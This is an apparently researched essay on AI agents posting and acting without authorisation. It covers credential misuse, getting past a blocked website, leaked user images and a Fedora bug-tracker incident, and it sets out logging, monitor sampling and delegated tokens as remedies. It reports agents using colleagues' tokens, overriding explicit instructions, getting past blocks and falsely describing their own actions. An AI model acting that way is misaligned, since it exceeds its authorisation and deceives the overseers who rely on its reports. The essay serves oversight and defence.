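Another explanation is that the permissions were unclear. People leave tokens on computers so that programs can use them, and few operators write down which tokens are for the agent. An agent with broad permissions that finds such a token could reasonably treat it as one of its tools. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* makes the similar but more general point that agents with a broad enough goal and access to the real world can find and exploit ambiguities in the rules.

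This explanation fits the Slack case quite well, but not several of the others. Opus 4.6 knew that the GitHub token belonged to someone else. In another internal case, it misused a feature by setting an option whose name included the words DO_NOT_USE_FOR_SOMETHING_ELSE_OR_YOU_WILL_BE_FIRED. Opus 4.8 sometimes kept retrying requests after an error although its instructions said not to. It acknowledged in its reasoning that their author had anticipated the error, but carried on because of "the overriding GOAL stated at top". Clearer rules reduced cheating on the impossible coding tasks, but these models also broke rules that were perfectly clear.

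Models may also have a weak grasp of whose authority a credential carries. A person who finds a colleague's key understands that having it does not give them permission to use it. A model might register who owns a token but treat ownership as a technical detail. In the Slack case, the model might have seen the token as a way to search the knowledge base and overlooked that using it meant speaking to colleagues as the user. The same weakness could explain why the LinkedIn agents accepted an unverified approval.

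The strongest evidence against this comes from interpretability research, which examines a model's internal activity as well as what it writes. When Anthropic analysed cases of unwanted behaviour by Mythos Preview, it regularly found that internal representations of rule violation and security risk were active during the act, even when the model's written reasoning gave no clear sign of them. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 is also aware that such actions are transgressive while it carries them out.

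That makes simple ignorance unlikely, at least in those cases, but it does not show how well the models understand authority. A representation of rule violation might be active because the model has just read a warning, and a model can represent an action as risky without representing whose permission it needs. For example, when Opus 4.8 met a blocked website, it recognised that its plan was "getting into evasion territory", but gave itself permission to get past the block because it judged the task legitimate and the block probably a misconfiguration.

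The reward explanation seems the best of these for the GitHub case, because the model had the relevant fact and could easily have asked. The Slack case probably has several causes, including loose permissions that made it easy to overlook whose name the token would post under. All of this is inference from short descriptions of a few incidents, and the same behaviour could have different causes in different models.

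### How to tell the explanations apart

A developer could test this better by giving an agent the same task many times, such as opening a pull request without a GitHub login, and leaving a token within reach. The token would belong to the user in some runs and to a colleague in others. Some instructions would not mention tokens, while others would forbid the agent from using any the user had not supplied. After each run, the developer would ask the model who owned the token and who had agreed to its use.

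If unclear permissions are the main cause, explicitly banning use of the colleague's token should nearly eliminate the behaviour. If the model doesn't understand authority well, it should use the colleague's token about as readily as the user's when the instructions don't mention credentials, and it should answer the tester's questions poorly. If it answers correctly but uses the token despite the ban, the behaviour would need another explanation, such as a trained habit of finishing tasks even when that means breaking rules.

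To test for that habit directly, the developer would have to change the training. It could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, rewarding one only for finished work and the other for stopping to ask when it lacked a login. If the first copy borrowed tokens much more often, the reward would be at least part of the cause. The developer could also run the token test on versions saved at different points in training to see whether borrowing became more common.

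Irregular's tests would benefit from a similar comparison. The paper names insistent instructions as a contributing factor, but it doesn't report what the same agents did with calmer ones. Rerunning the backup server test without the line about urgent downloads would take little effort and would show how much that line mattered.

Outsiders can do that kind of experiment with any public model, but normally only the developer can rerun its training. This is one reason to support METR's request, reported by The Decoder, that independent experts investigating serious incidents be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

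The experiments would also have to resemble real work closely. Anthropic spent 24 hours testing Mythos Preview for dangerous behaviour before letting its staff use the model as an agent, and found no reason to hold it back. The most concerning behaviour appeared only later, when employees used the model for their jobs.

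## What harm does an unauthorised public message do?

Claude Opus 4.6 probably did no damage when it messaged a Slack bot from its user's account, but an agent at Meta answered a question on an internal forum and its answer led to a serious security incident. Both agents only posted text. The harm from a message depends on what it says, whose name is on it and how people respond. It can fall on readers who act on the message, the account holder, people whose data it reveals, people it attacks, and people who have to answer it or clean up afterwards.

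### Readers who act on the message

The Information, a technology news outlet, first reported the Meta incident in March 2026, using internal communications and an incident report. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. Meta describes this agent as similar to the open-source agent OpenClaw. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), the answer was meant only for the engineer.

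The answer was also wrong. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) recounts that the employee who had asked the question followed the answer. Engineers could then see company and user data they were not authorised to view, for almost two hours. Meta rated the incident SEV1, the second-highest level on its internal scale.

Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, said that "no user data was mishandled". The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that there is no evidence of anyone exploiting the access, though Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* suggests this may have been luck. Engadget adds that Meta's internal report cited other, unspecified issues behind the breach, so the bad advice was one of several causes. That is unsurprising, since one employee following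 bad advice shouldn't be enough to expose that much data.

The agent clearly lacked permission to post, but it may not have used the wrong account. Neither The Verge nor The Decoder gives the name on the post, so it may have appeared under the engineer's account or the agent's own. Readers could at least tell from the disclaimer in the footer that software had written it. Clayton told The Verge that the employee's own reply in the thread showed they knew they were dealing with a bot.

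Clayton also pointed out that the agent only answered a question, and that the engineer who acted on the answer could have avoided the incident by knowing better or making other checks. That is true, and a person could have given the same bad advice. But it is not very reassuring, because even an agent whose permissions give it no access to a system can still change it by persuading someone who does have access.

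By posting without approval, the agent removed an opportunity to catch the error, but it is harder to say how much this mattered. If the agent had shown its answer only to the engineer, the engineer might have noticed the mistake. The Verge also notes that a human might have done more testing before sharing the advice. But the engineer might have posted the answer without checking it, and it is unclear whether the engineer intended to post one at all.

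### The person whose name is on it

The account holder has to deal with whatever readers conclude from the message. Shane Mac's head of product thought Mac had meant to share the company's bank balance. nibzard, whose agent filed a bug report overnight, could have lost access to a project for spamming it.

kody-w got praise, which seems like the opposite of harm. But if the dark mode had broken something, other contributors would reasonably have asked kody-w to explain code that kody-w did not know existed.

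Some of the harm comes more slowly. Once Ruth's colleagues learn that an agent has posted as her, they have a reason to doubt her next message, even if she wrote it herself. She may have to confirm important requests by phone. A dishonest person can also exploit this doubt by blaming an agent for an embarrassing message they wrote themselves.

### Why a familiar name adds to the harm

Readers use the sender's name to decide how carefully to check a message. *Social Phishing* (Jagatic et al., 2007) measured a strong version of this effect. The researchers emailed Indiana University students a link to a page that asked for their university password. Some emails appeared to come from a friend, whom the researchers had found through public social network pages, and others came from a stranger with a university address. When the email appeared to come from a friend, 72% of students entered their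 password, compared with 16% when it came from a stranger.

The gap is probably smaller for a typical message from an agent, such as a bug report, because it contains steps that a reader can try. Someone who receives an email with a link has little to judge it by except the sender. Still, the experiment measured what people did, which is more useful here than asking them whom they trust.

It is less clear how much readers discount a message when they know that AI wrote it. Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested this with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made it seem less accurate, even when it was true or a person had written it, but the effect was only a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that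 people making estimates and forecasts gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

The Meta employee's behaviour fits the second result better. People may expect software to answer technical questions correctly, and the employee followed the answer despite the disclaimer. Readers may therefore not check a post even when it appears under the agent's own name.

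Posting under someone else's name does a different kind of damage, because it misleads even careful readers. A colleague who sees Ruth's name on a diagnosis may know that she understands the test system and doesn't blame other teams without checking first. Those are good reasons to believe Ruth, but not to believe a comment that Tom's agent wrote. If the comment had appeared under the agent's name, the colleague might still have trusted it too much or too little, but would have been judging the right author.

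### How far a correction helps

Suppose Ruth finds the comment the next day and replies that she didn't write it. Some readers will miss her reply, and those who see it may still be influenced by the original.

People can keep relying on a claim after learning that it was corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Johnson and Seifert (1994) had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire. They did so less when the correction came with another explanation, such as evidence of arson.

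Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* and found that, on average, corrections removed most but not quite all of the effect of false information. Corrections worked less well when the falsehood came from a credible source, when people had seen it repeatedly, and when the correction came late. They worked better when they came from the same source as the falsehood.

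Ruth's good reputation makes the false comment harder to correct, and she may not find out about it for weeks, as happened to kody-w. Her one advantage is that readers think she is the source, which may make her correction more convincing. But the studies covered people correcting their own statements, whereas Ruth would be denying that she made the statement, which readers may be less likely to believe.

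The warehouse experiment also suggests that "That wasn't me" may not be enough. It deals with her part, but leaves readers with no explanation for the failing test except the claim that the third team broke it. If that claim is false, she or Tom should find the real cause and post that too.

A correction cannot undo what a reader has already done. At Meta, a reply saying that the advice was wrong might have stopped a second employee from following it, but somebody would still have had to restrict access to the data.

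### People whose data it reveals

A message that reveals private information can do harm even if nobody trusts the sender. A correction doesn't help, because the information is usually true.

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had sent data from its internal training and testing systems to outside websites. According to *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026), there were 53 instances in which the agents had uploaded to image-hosting sites images that people had given to ChatGPT. The links were unlisted, so the sites did not advertise them, but anyone who obtains such a link can generally open it.

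The agents had access to the images because OpenAI trains its models partly on data from ChatGPT's consumers. OpenAI excludes business and enterprise data unless an administrator opts in, but consumers have to opt out, and the affected users had not. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) reports OpenAI's position that these users had agreed to the use of their data for training, though they may just never have changed a setting. Even if they did agree to training, that did not mean they agreed to have their images published. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* that OpenAI itself called the posting "not an appropriate use of this data".

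Before training on such data, OpenAI removes account details and filters out names, contact details and account numbers. OpenAI says it therefore cannot link the images back to accounts. This gives the users some protection, but presumably it also prevents OpenAI from telling them that their pictures were online. A photograph can still identify someone by a face or by an address on an envelope. In *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026) cite three people familiar with the company's practices who said the process may miss some personal information.

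OpenAI declined to say whether the images identified real people or were AI-generated. It also declined to say when the agents posted them, although Constantin reports that it was before the safeguards OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face breach. Constantin describes 53 images, but The Brussels Times says the 53 cases could refer to users, each of whom might have uploaded several pictures.

Outsiders can't judge how much harm the agents did without knowing what the images show and who opened them. Fifty-three cartoons would hardly matter, but a single medical photograph could matter a great deal to the patient. By the time of the disclosure, the hosting sites had removed most of the images and OpenAI was trying to get the rest taken down, but anyone who had already saved a copy could still have it.

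The affected data came from consumers, but Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, told Mills that something similar could plausibly happen at a business. An agent with access to sensitive information might reveal some of it while carrying out an employee's instruction, much as Mac's finance agent did.

### People it attacks

A message can also harm someone who never used an agent and has no connection with the account. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agent Ash emailed its whole contact list a false claim that a named man was threatening people. Another agent published an attack on a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a library for drawing charts.

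Readers often assume that someone who publicly accuses a colleague has a reason, because a false accusation would put the accuser's own reputation at risk. When an agent posts an accusation from Ruth's account, only Ruth's reputation is at risk. Her colleagues may still take the accusation seriously because they think Ruth wrote it and would not accuse someone lightly.

The people accused can't easily defend themselves either. The third team can ask Ruth for her evidence, but she has none. They may then spend a day arguing with her or looking for a nonexistent mistake in their own code. If they can only deny the claim, they also face the problem seen in the warehouse experiment, where a denial worked less well without another explanation.

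### People who answer it or clean up

Even a true and polite message takes up someone's time. Uri Shaked spent perhaps a few minutes reading nibzard's bug report and replying to it before he learned that an agent had filed it. The administrator of a small German programming wiki had far more to do, because OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits and kept posting after the administrator began deleting their pages, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026).

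ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the agents also left data for other agents to find on a high-school teacher's chemistry site and the personal websites of Polish technology workers. The owners of such sites are unlikely to have a security team. An agent can write a comment in seconds, but a person may need much longer to find it, work out what it is and check whether anything else on the site has changed.

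Unauthorised messages also create work for the company responsible. By early October, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by its agents and was reviewing roughly 50 petabytes of data, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026). These figures include break-ins and other misconduct, so they greatly overstate the work caused by unauthorised posts alone. OpenAI says that a notice does not automatically mean a significant security incident, but an organisation that receives one still has to check.

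### Are most of these messages harmless?

One could object that these are the worst cases. nibzard's bug report was clear and useful, and at least one person liked Gastown's dark mode. Constantin notes that the information some of OpenAI's agents reposted from the US Securities and Exchange Commission was already public. If most unauthorised messages are like these, stopping them could do more harm, through lost bug reports, than it prevents.

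The objection is probably right about the typical message. Journalists write about data breaches, not about agents that report a bug, so the known cases almost certainly make these messages look more harmful than they are. There may be thousands of harmless ones that nobody has noticed. Some harmful ones also go unreported because the account holder never discovers them, but they seem unlikely to outweigh the bias in press coverage.

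But it is hard to tell in advance which messages will be harmless. The reply at Meta was also meant to help a colleague with a technical problem, and it was convincing enough that the colleague followed it. A good bug report is safer mainly because it goes to a maintainer, who can repeat the steps and check the logs before changing anything. If nibzard's agent had misunderstood the fault, Shaked would probably have lost an hour finding out. An employee who follows bad advice on a live system may not discover the mistake until it has done damage.

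The harm a message can do depends less on its quality than on what it reveals, whom it names and what it tells people to do. A mediocre bug report that names nobody and reveals nothing private is a small risk even if it is wrong, whereas a well-written instruction to change who can see a database is a large one. A confident accusation against a colleague can do harm however carefully the agent has phrased it.

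The benefits also rarely depend on posting without approval. nibzard could have read the report in the morning and filed it then, and Wokwi would have received it only a few hours later. A busier developer, though, might never have filed it. Delay matters more if an agent discovers overnight that a server is leaking customers' data, but an operator can foresee that kind of emergency and approve such alerts beforehand, including who should receive them and which account to use.

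## How can people find out that an agent posted, and on whose authority?

In the spring of 2026, an AI agent apparently spent weeks changing bug reports at Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system built by volunteers and staff of the software company Red Hat. It used the account of a real contributor who had been active in Bugzilla, the project's bug tracker, since at least 2016. Fedora's developers worked out fairly quickly what the agent had done but could not establish who was running it.

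### The Fedora case

On May 27, Adam Williamson, a quality-assurance developer, wrote to the account holder and copied two Fedora mailing lists. Williamson had learned that morning that the account holder seemed to be using "some kind of agentic AI system", and had started checking the account's Bugzilla history. AI Beat (2026), a second-hand source, reports that another contributor had first noticed suspicious changes and mentioned them in a chat channel.

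The agent had assigned dozens of bugs to the account holder, who did not seem to maintain any of the affected packages and so could not fix them in Fedora. It had closed some bugs as soon as it proposed a fix to the project that wrote the software, before any fix had reached Fedora's users. It had closed others as "not a bug", sometimes with a comment that mostly repeated the original report. In one comment, it confidently blamed a user's firmware and recommended installing a driver, which Williamson considered difficult and potentially problematic.

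The most serious problem was in Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora. The agent used a GitHub account to submit a patch that was supposed to stop installations from failing. LWN's *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026) reports that the patch instead preserved a kernel option that seemed unrelated to the fault. harryfrecker (2026), who had reported the fault, had already tried a suggested kernel option, but the installation still failed. When reviewers objected, the agent replied with justifications that, in Williamson's words, "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix".

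The Anaconda team had released two of the agent's patches in version 45.5 on May 26, the day before Williamson's message. The team then removed them from the code and, according to AI Beat, released a corrected version on June 2.

Martin Kolman, an Anaconda developer, wrote that the team had spent a lot of time reviewing work from what looked like an eager new contributor. The replies were a bit weird but always plausible, and the contributor never ignored a question. He added that the early stages of a real attack could look much the same. In the xz attack, discovered in 2024, someone spent about two years earning the trust of a small software project before adding a back door to its code. Williamson, however, had found nothing that looked outright malicious in this case.

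### Three explanations and one log

Later on May 27, the account holder replied that they had not been running the AI system and that someone else had obtained their credentials. The account holder said they had regained access to their GitHub and Fedora accounts, named their official GitHub account, and promised to mark anything they had personally verified with a made-up word.

Williamson noticed that the GitHub account was an hour old. The emails also read unlike the account holder's earlier ones and had different headers, the technical lines that describe how an email was sent. Williamson suspected that an AI model had written them or helped to, and listed three possibilities:

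- The account holder was telling the truth and was back in control.
- Nobody had stolen anything, and the account holder had been running the agent all along.
- An intruder still controlled the account holder's email and had written the replies.

The hour-old account counts against the first explanation, since someone who has regained a GitHub account should have an older one to point to. But a worried person might open a new account to be safe. The unfamiliar headers could come from an intruder or just a new phone, and an innocent person could have used a chatbot to help write a stressful email.

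The account holder announced the made-up word on a public list, where anyone could copy it, so its presence in a post did not prove who wrote the post. In *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere*, a Hacker News discussion of LWN's article, one reader told Google's Gemini to end every statement with the word, and it did.

The evidence does not establish that the account was stolen. It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* treats the theft as a fact, but LWN's *Fedora*, a later article about the project's login rules, still calls it "alleged".

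Bugzilla's history could not show which of the three explanations was right. It records which account changed a bug, what it changed and when, and those entries would be the same under all three, or if the account holder had made every change by hand. Like any log of authenticated actions, the history doesn't distinguish between a person, that person's agent and an intruder.

The GitHub records were even less useful because GitHub had disabled one of the accounts involved, and its comments then appeared under "ghost", the placeholder name for deleted users. LWN writes that this made it difficult, if not impossible, to piece together everything the agent had done there.

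### Would two-factor login have helped?

The case restarted an old argument about two-factor login, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Daniel Berrangé, a Red Hat engineer, wrote to Fedora's developer list that if the account holder's story was true, it was rather embarrassing for the project. GitHub had required a second factor since 2023, while Fedora still let most people log in with only a password.

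The project had discussed two-factor login after the xz attack, but only recommended it. Zbyszek (2024) announced that provenpackagers, experienced members who can change almost any package, "SHOULD" turn it on, and added that nobody would enforce or check this.

Michael Catanzaro, another developer, used two-factor login almost everywhere except Fedora, even though an intruder with a packager's account could send malware more or less directly to users. He objected that two-factor login worked badly with Fedora's system for keeping people logged in, and he wanted that fixed before Fedora made it mandatory. Williamson replied that the project had been waiting years for such fixes and should require two-factor login even if the experience was bad.

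In June, gotmax23 proposed requiring two-factor authentication (2FA) for Fedora's provenpackagers (*Should we require 2FA for provenpackagers?*). By a quick count, 59 of the 114 members had not set it up. Fedora's steering committee approved the rule by seven votes to none, with one abstention, and Maxwell (2026) announced that existing members had until September 24 to comply. In *Upcoming Change Proposal for making 2FA mandatory for all packagers*, decathorpe (2026) asked for volunteers to help with a wider rule, which would cover 1,376 people and require work on several login systems.

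The new rule is sensible, but it probably would not have prevented this case. Fabio Valentini pointed out on the list that the agent had acted on Bugzilla and GitHub, which have their own accounts, and he was not sure Bugzilla's ordinary login supported a second factor. GitHub did require one, but anyone who opens a new GitHub account can use their own phone for it. If the second explanation is right, the account holder would have entered the code and then let the agent work. A second factor makes a stolen password harder to use, but it can't show who is acting after login.

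### Reconstructing a post from three records

An organisation that runs both its agents and its login system can trace an agent's post much better than Fedora could. Tom's agent, for example, posted its comment with the token Ruth had left on a shared machine. Suppose the team blamed in the comment complains to Ruth, and she asks the company's security staff to investigate.

They have three records. The platform's log comes from the bug tracker and lists what each account did. The agent's run log, which the agent's software keeps, lists the instructions it received, the tools it called and the results. The third record comes from the login provider, the company system that checks employees' passwords and issues tokens for its other services. The relevant entries might look like this:

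| Time | Record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| March 3, 10:12 | Login provider | Ruth logs in on the shared machine with a password and a phone code, and receives a token for the bug tracker |
| June 9, 8:55 | Login provider | Ruth logs in on her laptop |
| June 9, 13:40 | Login provider | Tom logs in on the shared machine |
| June 9, 13:52 | Agent's run log | Tom asks why the test keeps failing |
| June 9, 14:05 | Agent's run log | The agent opens a settings file and reads a token |
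| June 9, 14:07 | Agent's run log | The agent sends a comment to the bug tracker, without asking Tom |
| June 9, 14:07 | Platform | Ruth's account adds the comment from the shared machine, using the token from March 3 |

The platform's log shows what happened on the bug tracker and which credential was used. Without it, the staff would know that the agent had tried to post, but they would have to rely on the agent's software to tell whether the bug tracker had accepted the comment. They would also have no easy way to find other posts made with the same token, perhaps by someone else's agent.

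The login provider's log shows that Ruth obtained the credential herself in March, with her phone in hand, so nobody stole her password to create it. Without this record, the staff could not rule out that a thief had logged in as Ruth and left the credential on the shared machine.

Only the run log shows what Tom asked for. The other two records show only that someone or something used Ruth's token on a machine where Tom was logged in. Without the run log, Tom would be the obvious suspect, and he might well be accused of writing the comment himself and signing it with a colleague's name. He could say that an agent did it, but that wouldn't clear him, because a guilty person could say the same thing.

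The run log is useful only if ordinary software writes it as the agent works. A model's own summary can't replace it, because a model can describe its actions falsely, as Claude Mythos Preview did when it labelled a real GitHub comment a dry run. The staff also need a way to match the records. They can match them by time here because the agent posted only one comment, but if fifty agents shared the machine, or its clock were ten minutes slow, they would need an identifier that appeared in both logs. A token that names both the user and the agent would make matching easier.

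Even complete logs don't include what people said to each other in person. Ruth may have told Tom over lunch that he could use her token, or Tom may have told a colleague that he wanted the third team blamed in public. The staff still have to ask Ruth and Tom, but they can ask much better questions after reading the logs.

Fedora's developers had only the first of these records, and on GitHub only part of it. A login record might have shown an unfamiliar computer using the account, which would have made theft a more likely explanation. But people also run their own agents on rented computers in other countries. The agent's run log would probably have settled the matter, but whoever was running the agent had it.

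### Four ways to notice

Investigations start only after somebody notices a problem. Williamson dated the first suspicious change to April 7 (the same message also mentions April 27, perhaps by mistake) and found regular activity from May 12. Fedora's developers therefore took 50 days to notice the problem after the first change, or 15 days after the regular activity began.

The account holder is best placed to recognise a post they did not make, if they see it. With an email notification, Ruth would have learned within minutes that a comment had been posted on a bug report under her name. Services often leave such emails off by default, because people don't usually need to hear about something they just did. GitHub offers them as an option, and if it had been on, kody-w could have learned about the Gastown change the day the agent submitted it rather than weeks later.

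People stop reading notices that arrive forty times a day, so it would help to send them only for unusual posts, such as a first contribution to a project. Notices also reach whoever controls the mailbox, so if an intruder still had access to the Fedora contributor's email, they would have received the warnings too.

A platform can also look for unusual hours or volume. The Fedora account had been quiet since January, then took over dozens of bugs in about two weeks. An automatic alert for anyone who claims several bugs a day in packages they don't maintain might have caught it by mid-May. The same alert would have missed nibzard's agent, which filed only one bug report. That agent worked overnight, but this would have been weak evidence because many programmers do too.

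The third method is a monitor, a program (often another AI model) that reads an agent's actions and flags suspicious ones. Unlike the platform, a monitor can compare an action with the task, so it might detect that Tom had asked for a diagnosis and that the agent was about to publish one. METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every incident in its catalogue. But normally only the operator can run such a monitor. Fedora's developers could not read the actions of somebody else's agent, and an operator's monitor cannot detect a thief using a stolen token on another computer.

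The remaining way to find out is through readers, who were the ones who noticed at Fedora. They can judge whether a comment makes sense, which is hard for an alert based on volume. But they are not reliable. The Anaconda team read the agent's patches closely, argued with it, and still merged them. Readers who like a post also have little reason to report it. Gastown's users saw a nice dark mode, and one of them praised the wrong author for it.

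Some projects now use their pull request templates to ask contributors whether AI wrote the patch and, if so, what the prompt was, as Brian Proffitt of Red Hat describes in RedMonk's *Somebody is always paying the token bill* (2026). This should work well with honest, attentive contributors. But Fedora already required people to disclose their use of AI, and the policy made no visible difference in this case, since an agent can leave the disclosure blank or fill it in wrongly.

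### What a sample catches

Reviewing every agent action costs money, so operators sometimes check only a sample. Anthropic, for example, checked about 10% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Suppose a monitor reads a random 10% of actions and never makes a mistake about the ones it reads. If an agent makes one bad post, the monitor has a 10% chance of catching it. If the agent makes ten, the chance of missing any particular one is 0.9, and the chance of missing all ten is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.35. The monitor therefore catches at least one of them about 65% of the time. In general, if it reads a share p of actions, its chance of catching at least one of n bad posts is

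1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A 10% sample has a 90% chance of including at least one bad post if there are 22 of them, and a 95% chance if there are 29. Sampling is therefore much better at finding an agent that repeatedly makes bad posts than at catching a single incident. It would very likely have caught an agent that reassigned dozens of bugs, but would probably have missed one that opened a single pull request in kody-w's name.

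Catching one bad post in ten also leaves nine to find, but one discovery gives people a reason to look for the rest, as Williamson did by reviewing everything the account had done in Bugzilla that year. The delay before the first discovery can matter more than the missed posts. If an agent makes one bad post a day, a 10% sample takes ten days on average to catch one, and by then readers may have acted on several.

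The calculation assumes that the monitor picks each action independently. If it picks whole tasks instead, and the agent makes all ten posts during one task, the chance of catching any of them falls to 10%. The calculation also assumes that the monitor recognises every bad post it reads. If it recognises only 80% of them, the chance of catching each post is 8%, and the chance of catching at least one of ten is about 57%.

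An operator can catch more of an agent's messages without reading more actions by checking every message and sampling the rest. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, mostly opening files and running tests, and ten of them are messages that other people will see. A random 10% sample contains 100 actions, of which on average one is a message. Reading all ten messages and a random 90 of the other actions takes about the same effort and misses no message. But the operator has to know which actions publish something, and that isn't always obvious when an agent can run any command.

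### Recognising an agent by its writing

Williamson was fairly sure from the style of the comments that an AI model had written them. Research suggests that people with the right experience can be good at recognizing AI writing and that most others are not.

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked people without special training whether stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The participants were right about half the time, no better than guessing, and brief training raised this only to about 55%. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) showed 300 articles to five people who often used such models for writing. The majority opinion of the five was wrong about only one article.

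Williamson and many other maintainers probably resemble the second group, because they see a lot of AI-written text. But a bug comment may be only twenty words long, which gives them much less to judge than an article of several hundred words. Williamson also had dozens of comments from one account, which together are much stronger evidence than any single comment.

Software that detects AI-written text has mistaken a lot of human writing for AI output. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English-language exam before ChatGPT existed. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but almost none of the essays by American schoolchildren. The detectors relied heavily on predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing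 in a second language tend to use more common, predictable words. Newer detectors may do better, but an international project such as Fedora has good reason to be careful with them.

Behaviour, like style, can be an unreliable sign that an agent posted. The classifier in *A ground-truth dataset and classification model for detecting bots in GitHub issue and PR comments* (Golzadeh, Decan and colleagues, 2021) separated bots from people very accurately, largely because older bots posted nearly the same comment again and again. An AI agent writes a new comment for each bug, so its comments mostly lack this repetition. *Human, Bot or Both?* (Cassee, Kitsanelis and colleagues, 2021) points out that such classifiers also label a whole account, which a person and a program may share. An agent that posts with its user's login creates this kind of shared account.

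Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if unauthorised posts are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 comments on a forum come from agents that nobody authorised. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the others will flag 90 comments correctly and 198 incorrectly, so more than two-thirds of its flags will be false alarms.

Detecting the author's style doesn't show who authorised a post either. Ruth may have asked an agent to write a comment, read it carefully and approved it, which makes the post entirely hers even though an AI wrote the text. If Tom typed a clumsy comment himself while using Ruth's login, it would pass the detector and still be unauthorised.

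These mistakes can harm the account holder. Williamson's first message, sent to two public lists, told the account holder that their AI system was doing more harm than good. The message was polite and a reasonable reading of the evidence, but if the account holder's reply was true, they learned that someone had stolen their accounts at about the same time as the whole project was told, in effect, that they were careless with AI. Williamson later apologised for any offence caused by mentioning that the account holder might have been running the agent all along. A volunteer who gets such a message by mistake may leave. It would be safer to first send the account holder a link to the post and ask whether they made it, preferably through a channel other than the account in question.

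## Should an agent have an account of its own?

Ruth got the complaint about the bug comment because Tom's agent had used her login. If the agent had posted from an account called Triage Agent, the third team would have complained to whoever ran the agent. If the agent in the Fedora case had used a similar account, Fedora's developers would have known from the first changed bug that they were dealing with software.

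*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and research, cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right. The others run agents on shared keys (45.6%) or on people's logins.

### Three ways to give an agent access

With impersonation, the agent uses a person's login, so the platform can identify only that person. With a service account, the platform can identify only the agent. With delegation, each request includes a token that identifies both the person and the agent.

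| | Impersonation | Service account | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do readers see? | The user's name | The agent's name | Either name or both, depending on the platform |
| What can the operator revoke without locking out a person? | A token issued only to the agent, but not a password or browser session it shares with the user | The agent's account | The agent's permission to act for that user |
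| What still goes wrong? | Nobody can tell the agent's posts from the user's | The name doesn't show who asked, and people may reach things through the agent that they can't open themselves | Both names can be correct on a message the user never wanted |

Impersonation, in which an agent acts through its user's account, has a worse reputation than it deserves. It takes almost no setup, and the agent can reach only what the user can. If the user reads and approves a message, it should carry their name, just as a letter typed by an assistant would. Impersonation becomes a problem when the agent posts messages the user hasn't seen.

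When something goes wrong, a service account protects the agent's user better than the user's own account does. If nibzard's overnight agent had filed its bug report from its own account, an annoyed maintainer could have blocked that account and left nibzard's alone. But when a post comes from a service account, readers can't tell who asked for it, which was the problem with Helper, the account that four hundred employees shared.

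Delegation is meant to keep both pieces of information, and it depends on what the token contains.

### A token with two names in it

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how to produce such a token. It was published in 2020 as an internet standard, RFC 8693.

Suppose Ruth asks an agent called triage-agent to comment on a bug report. The agent's software sends two tokens to the company's login provider. One represents Ruth, and the other represents the agent. The login provider checks both, applies the company's rules and issues a new token for the bug tracker. Its contents might look like this:

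```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://bugs.example.com",
  "sub": "ruth@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "triage-agent@example.com" },
  "scope": "bugs:read comment:write",
  "exp": 1781100900
}
```

The bug tracker checks the login provider's signature on these fields. It also checks that it accepts tokens from this issuer ("iss") and that the token is meant for it ("aud"), so a token for the company wiki would fail here. Then it checks that the expiry time ("exp") hasn't passed. That time is given in seconds since the start of 1970 and corresponds to 14:15 UTC on June 10, 2026. If the login provider issued the token at 14:05, the agent has ten minutes to use it.

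The scope lets the agent read bugs and add comments, but not close bugs. The subject ("sub") is Ruth, so the tracker checks whether she may comment on this report. The actor ("act") is triage-agent, so the tracker can also apply rules about agents, such as keeping them out of reports on security flaws. If the request passes, the tracker can log both names.

If the agent's software had sent only Ruth's token, the login provider could not have issued a delegated one. The new token would have lacked the "act" line, which is the only way the tracker can distinguish delegation from impersonation, so the tracker would have treated the agent as Ruth.

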